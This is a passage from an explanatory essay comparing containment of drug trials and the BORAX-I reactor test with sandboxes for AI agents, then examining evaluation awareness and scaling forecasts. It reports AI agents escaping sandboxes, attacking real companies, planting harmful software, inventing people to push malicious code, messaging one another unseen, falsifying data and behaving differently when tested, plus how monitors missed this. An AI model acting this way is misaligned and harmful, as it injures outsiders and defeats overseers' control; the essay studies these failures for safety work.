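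Some people volunteer repeatedly, and their risks add up. At the average rate in Pfizer's trials, someone who took part in 20 would have about a 6% chance of at least one serious event, though not necessarily one caused by a drug. Traces of one drug can also distort the results of the next trial. Britain has a national system to stop people from volunteering too often, but Reijntjes and colleagues report that the National Health Service does not use the system for its own trials on patients.

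Consent can only ensure that volunteers know what the researchers know, so it can't protect them from a danger the researchers haven't recognised. In Rennes, the volunteers knew less than the researchers did, although the consent form included a promise to tell them about any significant new information. The other volunteers had alerted staff to the sick man's condition on Sunday evening, but on Monday morning nobody told them how he was before giving them their next dose.

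Volunteers also need compensation if a trial injures them. Attarwala reports that after the TGN1412 trial, the British regulator found that the organisers had not properly checked the insurance cover. A small firm with one drug may have little money left once that drug has failed, so injured volunteers may depend entirely on the insurance.

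## Barriers around dangerous tests, from reactors to AI sandboxes

A drug trial can limit harm by treating few people, but a runaway nuclear reactor can harm bystanders miles away. Engineers testing how a reactor fails therefore need a barrier around it. They can use distance, strong walls, a small quantity of dangerous material, and a way to stop the test.

### The desert in Idaho

In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission chose a naval proving ground in Idaho for its National Reactor Testing Station. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho*, fewer than 10,000 people could live near the site, and its weather and geology had to keep contamination out of lakes and rivers. The station covered 890 square miles and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Idaho Falls, ID*, 52 reactors have stood there.

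According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Inventing the Testing Station*, each reactor had two safety zones around it. The Commission controlled access to the inner zone, where an accident might be severe, and set its radius by a formula based on the reactor's power. The outer zone could contain a small population. Where possible, planners kept reactors five miles apart.

Distance is a barrier that tolerates errors in estimating radiation. Radiation from a small source spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the dose to a quarter, and the air absorbs some of what is left. If the radiation is 70% stronger than engineers estimated, about 30% more distance makes up for it, because the square root of 1.7 is about 1.3. This doesn't apply to a radioactive cloud, which moves with the wind.

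### The destruction of BORAX-I

The designers of BORAX-I, a small experimental reactor that first ran in 1953, wanted to know whether boiling water could keep a reactor safe. This type of reactor needs water to slow its neutrons and sustain the chain reaction. If the reaction speeds up too much, the water boils, steam pushes liquid water out of the core, and the reaction weakens. To test this, the team used a spring to throw a control rod out of the core, which made the power surge. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* records more than two hundred experiments in fourteen months, with the team raising the power gradually. The reactor shut itself down every time, sometimes after throwing scalding water 150 feet into the air.

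In July 1954 the team deliberately ran the reactor hard enough to melt some of its fuel. From a few milder tests, they had predicted a release of about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy, which would melt about 4% of the fuel plates. Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* reports that the reactor released about 135 megawatt-seconds, almost 70% more, and that most of the core melted. The measurement was uncertain by about 20%, and a separate chemical analysis gave 109 megawatt-seconds, but both results were well above the prediction.

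Dietrich put the error down to extrapolation. In the fastest earlier test that summer, the power had multiplied by about 2.7 every 13 milliseconds. In the final test, it did so every 2.6 milliseconds. Steam forms only at the surface of a fuel plate, and in such a fast surge the middle of the plate gets much hotter than the surface, so the plate can start to melt before there is enough steam to stop the reaction.

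Such predictions can also be accurate. When American engineers later destroyed a Kiwi reactor, a type built for nuclear rockets, the result matched their calculations almost exactly, according to Time's *nuclear energy destruction on jackass flats*. But nobody can be sure beforehand whether a prediction is accurate, so the barrier has to allow for a bad one.

At BORAX-I some parts of the barrier failed completely. The steel reactor tank was built for a pressure of 125 pounds per square inch, but the explosion reached at least 6,000 and broke it into pieces. The control rods took about a second to drop into the core, too slowly to stop the fuel from heating up in about a hundredth of a second. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst*, when project leader Walter Zinn shouted to the physicist at the controls to put the rods back in, the physicist replied that one of them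 was flying through the air.

The other safeguards worked. The reactor was small and had produced little energy over its lifetime, so it contained little radioactive waste. At full power, Hanford's first reactor produced as much energy every half second as the BORAX-I explosion released. The crew worked by remote control from half a mile away, almost nine times as far as the fragments flew, and Dietrich reports no important radiation exposure there.

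The team had also called off the test the day before because the wind was unsuitable. On the day of the test, the wind carried the cloud over empty desert, but about two hours later the wind reversed. That afternoon, a monitoring station elsewhere on the site recorded about five times the normal background radiation. The level was back to normal by the next day.

Zinn had told the Commission that the worst imaginable result was having to close the immediate area for some weeks to clean it. The team ended up salvaging some equipment, burying the rest in place, and building the next reactor about 200 yards away. They had underestimated both the explosion and the mess, but half a mile of desert protected them.

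### Anthropic's four incidents

A sandbox for an AI agent serves the same purpose as the Idaho desert did for reactor tests. It matters most in tests of hacking skill, because the tester asks the agent to attack something. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden information. Anthropic switches off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do.

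In July 2026 Anthropic found that some of these exercises had been open to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built them. The prompt had described the exercises to the models as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed.

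| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its practice target went offline | It tried to abort the task eight times, but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software in a public code library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another upload |
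| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by software, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring but not conclusive. When Anthropic tried an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

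In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The models had been told that nothing was real, which partly excused them for treating real companies as part of the game. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest model involved, an internal research model, had stopped on its own.

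By September Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded this at only about 1% of its actions.

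The researchers also replayed the run with different evidence, starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the software. Stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

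Anthropic now blames two faults in the models' conduct: biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. The case in which the internal model backed away also became less reassuring, because when researchers replayed its run from that moment, it backed away again only about 5% of the time.

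To see how newer models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the gap between them and Mythos 5 is too large for that.

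These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm also correctly said that the setting was at least partly fake. The original review, by contrast, probably understates the danger. The three July incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which makes the behaviour look very rare. The reruns suggest that it was rare because the circumstances were rare, and that Mythos 5 would often do harm when it had an impossible task and a way out.

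### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI meant to seal its sandboxes, but its agents got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training and testing found weaknesses in a service that many sandboxes shared, then used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In July 2026, during a hacking test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

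OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not halt the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it and closed one known route. Testing then resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know that agents had been exchanging messages. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until 20 July. T2 Laboratories had made a similar mistake when it changed its recipe after each bad batch without finding the cause, and kept going.

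The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they had read that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had instead connected its agents to the internet on purpose, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have access too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several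 people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These counts are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suits AISI's explanation that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task.

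AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, much faster than OpenAI had. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring.

### The repairs

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that one compromised part should not be enough to give an agent internet access. It also extended its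 monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

As of mid-August, many jobs involving Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company was also investing in ways to have its own models continuously test the containment with simulated attacks.

Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff then had up to 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An agent might therefore have an hour before anyone stopped it. That is much shorter than the runs in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, but the harmful software from Mythos 5 was online for only about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it in that time.

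Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that, in the most urgent cases, acts without waiting for a person to decide. It watches for an agent probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. The company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

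Anthropic also has new rules for outside testers, who should cut off internet access by default and check before every test that it is off. They should have the model try to break out of its sandbox under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The prompt should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

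Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved. This may matter as much as the barriers, because impossible tasks played a part at all three organisations. OpenAI's agents talked mostly about tasks that no model had solved. The early Opus 4.6 had lost its target. At AISI, a mistake in some prompts led agents to think that no permitted solution existed, although other agents broke the rules even with the instructions they needed.

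Cutting off the internet makes a test less like real use. A hacker has the internet, so an agent tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI now wants a specific reason each time it grants access, and is building controls that allow some connections and block others. This keeps the test more realistic than a full cutoff would, but each permitted connection is a possible escape route. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had provided for installing software.

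### Why an agent is harder to contain than a reactor

The BORAX-I reactor experiment subjected its tank to a single burst of pressure. A small crack in the wrong place may never matter in a reactor's walls because nothing is searching for it, but a capable AI agent may try one route after another until it finds a gap.

As an invented example, suppose each attempt to escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of escaping. A hundred such agents make 10,000 attempts between them, so at least one will almost certainly succeed, and if the agents share what they learn, it can tell the others how. OpenAI's agents did share their discoveries in this way. A tester who had watched only one agent fail to escape would badly underestimate the risk.

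A sandbox also lacks the protection that distance gives a reactor test. When the BORAX-I team underestimated the explosion by 70%, the danger half a mile away rose only in proportion to the extra energy. An agent with a working internet connection can reach a company on another continent as easily as one next door. Designers can compensate by putting several barriers in series, but only if the barriers don't share a weakness. OpenAI's sandboxes were separate from one another but all relied on the same service.

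The amount of uranium in a reactor limits the energy it can release. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are limits on how long it runs, how many copies run at once, and which passwords and accounts it can use. These limits are weaker because an agent that gets out of its sandbox may pick up new passwords. Still, ending every run after two hours would have prevented at least some of what happened in runs that lasted all day.

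An agent's one advantage over a reactor is that it can respond to instructions. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. With three more steps between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction is therefore worth including, but relying on it as the barrier would be reckless.

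### The people outside

The volunteers in London and Rennes had signed consent forms, but Hugging Face, the security company and the software maintainer had agreed to nothing and didn't know that a test was going on. Neither did the patients whose doctors gave them thalidomide samples without saying that the drug was experimental. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

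Nobody asked the people of Idaho to consent to the BORAX-I reactor test, but the team waited for the right wind, had buses ready for an evacuation and arranged for the highway patrol to close the road if necessary. Testers of AI agents can't take precautions like these for outsiders, because nobody knows beforehand which company an escaped agent will attack. They also can't get consent from everyone on the internet, so their duty is to keep the agent contained and to tell people quickly if it escapes.

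### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Some of the evidence supports Anthropic's initial view. Someone made the common mistake of leaving a connection open, and the models then did what a hacking exercise requires. They used basic methods against poorly protected systems and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise, and it still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. On this view, the solution is careful engineering, and talk of misbehaving models distracts from it.

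The other two cases are harder to explain this way. OpenAI had closed its sandboxes to the internet, and the agents worked around the controls. The design had weaknesses, but nobody had left the connection open by mistake. AISI had opened the connection deliberately, and its agents still targeted people who had no part in the exercise.

The reruns also suggest that the setup doesn't explain everything, because models behaved differently in the same setup. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5, another current model, in 12%. Anthropic thinks training made part of the difference. When training Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that teach models to accept failure, partly because staff found the resulting version more usable, and it now calls that a mistake.

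Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and a company might have its own reasons to prefer either explanation. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident, and METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents.

The two explanations are compatible. An agent can reach outsiders only if it has an open connection, and its training affects what it does with that connection. The explosion at T2 Laboratories also began with an ordinary fault, a loss of cooling, which was deadly because of the reaction in the tank.

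## Whether tests of AI agents predict their behaviour in use

A sandbox can contain an AI agent safely and still give misleading test results if the agent behaves differently in use. Wind tunnel engineers address the equivalent problem by matching the Reynolds number in the test to that in use. This works because, at low speeds, they know everything that governs the flow around a given shape. A comparable test of an AI agent would have to match everything that governs the agent's behaviour in use, and researchers are still finding out what that includes.

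OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model OpenAI released in September, describes an experiment by AISI. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and everyone on it, so nobody was harmed. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The rate was about thirty times higher without the instruction, so a test that used only one wording would have badly misjudged Astra's behaviour under the other.

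### What differs between a test and real use

Real tasks are often longer than test tasks. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98.5%, it will finish only 22% of the time. A test of short tasks would have to be very large to distinguish between these two success rates.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the longest task that AI models can finish 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark estimates from an overall capability score, so part of the gap may come from that conversion.

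Automatic scoring also overstates agents' performance. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed one well-known programming benchmark. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support agent that Uber trained in a simulated environment. When scoring was based only on the outcome, the agent misrepresented its constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned a reward.

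A test may use a language model to simulate the agent's tools, and the model may report that a file still exists after the agent has deleted it. *AutoControl Arena* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the files and permissions as real code and using language models only to simulate the people in the scenario. Across nine leading models, the rate of risky behaviour was 21.7% under low pressure and 54.5% under high stress and temptation, so testing only under low pressure would have understated the higher rate by more than half.

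Most tests involve one agent at a time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI has since built a test in which an agent finds a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra followed them in none. OpenAI has noticed agents working for the same user contacting each other, but has not yet measured how often this happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for multi-agent environments that also show the conditions under which their results hold.

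Users who want to misuse an agent can keep trying. The security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6% chance, so a test that tried each attack once would understate the risk from repeated attempts.

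### Forecasting a large model from small ones

The closest thing AI developers have to a rule for scaling up is a scaling law. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers score the predictions by their loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave that token a probability of about one half.

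As developers use more computing power, *C*, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which often has the form

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and *A* and α come from fitting the curve to small training runs. Suppose three small runs, each ten times as large as the one before, give losses of 1.500, 1.294 and 1.131. The second drop is 79% of the first. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases will bring the loss to 1.001 and then 0.898. The developer has forecast the result of a run a hundred times larger than any it has paid for.

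These forecasts are good enough for companies to plan around. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, records that they regard the predictability of loss as a defining feature of their models. They measure loss on the company's own code, which the models cannot have seen in training. But a scaling law gives less assurance than matching the Reynolds number, which by Munk's argument puts a small model aircraft in the same physical situation as the full-sized one. A scaling law extends a trend from small language models to a large one in a different situation, much as engineers extrapolated from wind tunnel models to the C-141.

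Developers can also misjudge which training methods to use if they rely on small runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that judged the method by the small run might well drop it.

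The bigger limitation is that loss averages over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and a larger model raises the probability of predicting those tokens correctly from 1% to 50%. The skill has gone from nearly absent to useful, but the loss has fallen by only (ln 50)/10,000, or about 0.0004, which is too little to notice on the curve. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should still use loss as a shared measure of progress. He expects the next reduction in loss to bring major new abilities, but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

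Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good results on tasks. This training shapes much of the model's behaviour as an agent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) names this omission as a drawback of limits based on loss, although Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, uses loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

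Even two companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.54 per token.

### A trend that broke

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the first line would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 over the next nine months, whereas the second line gives 0.117.

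The cause of the break is not settled. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That fits public remarks by the company's president, though gw offers it only as the default explanation until a better one is found. The break may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text.

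A break like this shows that a trend over time is a poor guide when the method or the budget changes. It doesn't refute scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power for a fixed method. Earlier in the record, the models improved much more than the loss did. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved greatly through later stages of training. Tracking only the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

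Measures of ability have also departed from their past trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that each company sped up when it adopted the same method. If so, each company's past trend was a poor guide to its next model.

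### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

An AI agent may behave differently in a test than in use because, unlike a model wing in a wind tunnel, it can notice signs of the test. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it.

Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. In early 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to tempt it into scheming. Later that year Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and treats such counts as a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

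The other common method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

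Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the newest model did best. The questions that worked best for one model could leave another close to guessing, so the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. If the real transcripts in such an experiment come mainly from one company's models, a judge may be responding to those models' style.

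The wording of the question can greatly change the answer. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but usually did when asked where the interaction came from. These scores also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that could spot most tests might rarely consider the possibility unprompted, and a model could answer falsely to hide the ability.

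A third source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple formula using these numbers could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. The models therefore represent the difference internally, whether or not their output mentions it.

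### The figures for GPT-6 Astra

Apollo tested a nearly finished version of Astra over three days in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. OpenAI's system card gives Apollo's results together with figures from OpenAI's own simulation of coding work.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the written reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
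| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Records of the real coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The 27.7% figure is for GPT-5.5 rather than Astra's direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning. It is therefore unknown how much the rate rose from Sol to Astra in Apollo's tests, though OpenAI's simulation suggests a large rise. The setting matters at least as much as the model. Astra showed awareness about four times as often in Apollo's environments as in simulated office work.

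In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and Apollo had so little time to test it.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Suppose a model does harm in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks, which corresponds roughly to a score of 0.88, testers will see harm in 2% of runs and users will see it in 8% of tasks, so the tests understate the rate of harm fourfold. A tester who makes 100 runs still has an 87% chance of seeing the harm at least once, but no number of runs would reveal it if the model recognised every test.

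Studies conflict on whether real models behave like this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that how well openly available models detect a test can differ substantially from how much they change their behaviour because of it.

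Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence than comparisons between runs where it mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, because a model may mention tests most often in situations where it would have behaved well anyway. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers removed models' reasoning about tests, and the models then took covert actions more often. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several more, including work by Anthropic, in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal pattern linked to tests. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, but the size of the effect varies so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

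Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. An agent that thinks its target is fake has less reason to spare it, and in Anthropic's incidents models attacked real companies after calling them simulated. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 60 bad runs make it look more dangerous than it is.

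OpenAI's results on deliberately hard hacking tasks are ambiguous for a similar reason. The company planted a second, forbidden route to the answer. Sol seriously attacked this route in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. But Astra also reasoned a lot about whether the task was deliberately impossible. It may have avoided the forbidden route because OpenAI had trained it better against cheating in general, or because of its reasoning about what the testers might want to see.

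### Making tests more like real use

OpenAI tried to remove the signs of a test from its simulated coding work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, while another AI model imitated the tools. To check how realistic the endings were, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. A more capable judge might have told them apart more often.

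A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI excluded runs in which the models mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set.

This comparison has a weakness that more runs can't fix. The monitor judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misconduct, which would exaggerate the improvement. The simulation also starts each model near the end of a conversation that other models shaped, so it can't show how Astra would have handled the task from the beginning.

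Replayed conversations also keep traces of the model that first produced them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with messages from the model under test. The original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked, about as much as before the replacement. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested, which a developer can't fully do for a model that nobody has used yet.

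Test environments built from scratch can cover situations that ordinary work rarely produces. People preferred *AutoControl Arena* to Petri, Anthropic's simulator, for realism and consistency in 60% of comparisons. *AutoControl Arena*'s risk rates had a correlation of 0.87 with those that human testers found by hand. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't show that either method predicts behaviour in use, because the human results also came from tests. Two wind tunnels with the same fault can likewise give the same wrong result for an aircraft.

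### How much a passed test is worth

Apollo's caution about Astra follows from detection rates. If one model in five is dangerous and a test would catch 80% of those, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and that chance rises to 13%. Repeating the test helps little, because the same models will recognise it again.

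The trend supports this position. METR's *Notes* reports an experiment from November 2026 in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model with that skill could show its full ability on ability tests and behave as well as it can on alignment tests. Pachocki also expects such awareness to keep rising as loss falls.

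Optimists can answer that developers don't have to rely on any single test. Realistic simulations contain fewer signs of being a test, and records of real use involve no test at all. Developers can also look inside the model, suppress the pattern linked to tests and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods have different weaknesses, so together they should catch more than any one of them. The optimists' case is weakest for looking inside the model. A score of 0.7 leaves many mistakes, suppressing one pattern may disturb others, and outside testers usually can't examine a company's most advanced models in this way.

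Whether tests predict an agent's behaviour in use depends on the kind of harm. They do seem to predict everyday misconduct, such as using a password without asking. This behaviour is common enough to count, the records are large, and OpenAI's simulation could distinguish a model with serious flags in about one task in 1,600 from one with serious flags in about one in 740.

Rare and severe harm is harder to predict. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate for each could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks, and that limit applies only to tasks like these. Office coding seldom gives an agent the chance to seize a network or sabotage a safety test, so testers have to stage such a chance to see what the agent would do. Recent models tend to notice staged opportunities, so a clean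 result in a staged test should count for little unless the testers also show that the model took the situation to be real.

Developers could publish a forecast rate of misconduct before each release and the observed rate afterwards, using a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning. Comparing the two would show them how far to trust their methods. For much the same reason, Larcamp wanted chemical engineers to predict a pilot plant's performance before running it. A wrong forecast would at least show developers which differences between test and use they had left out.

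## Releasing AI systems in steps

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers also have to learn from real use. Staged release means giving an AI system to progressively larger groups, or giving it more freedom to act, as evidence accumulates. It is the AI counterpart of raising the dose in a first drug trial. A cautious developer would take five steps:

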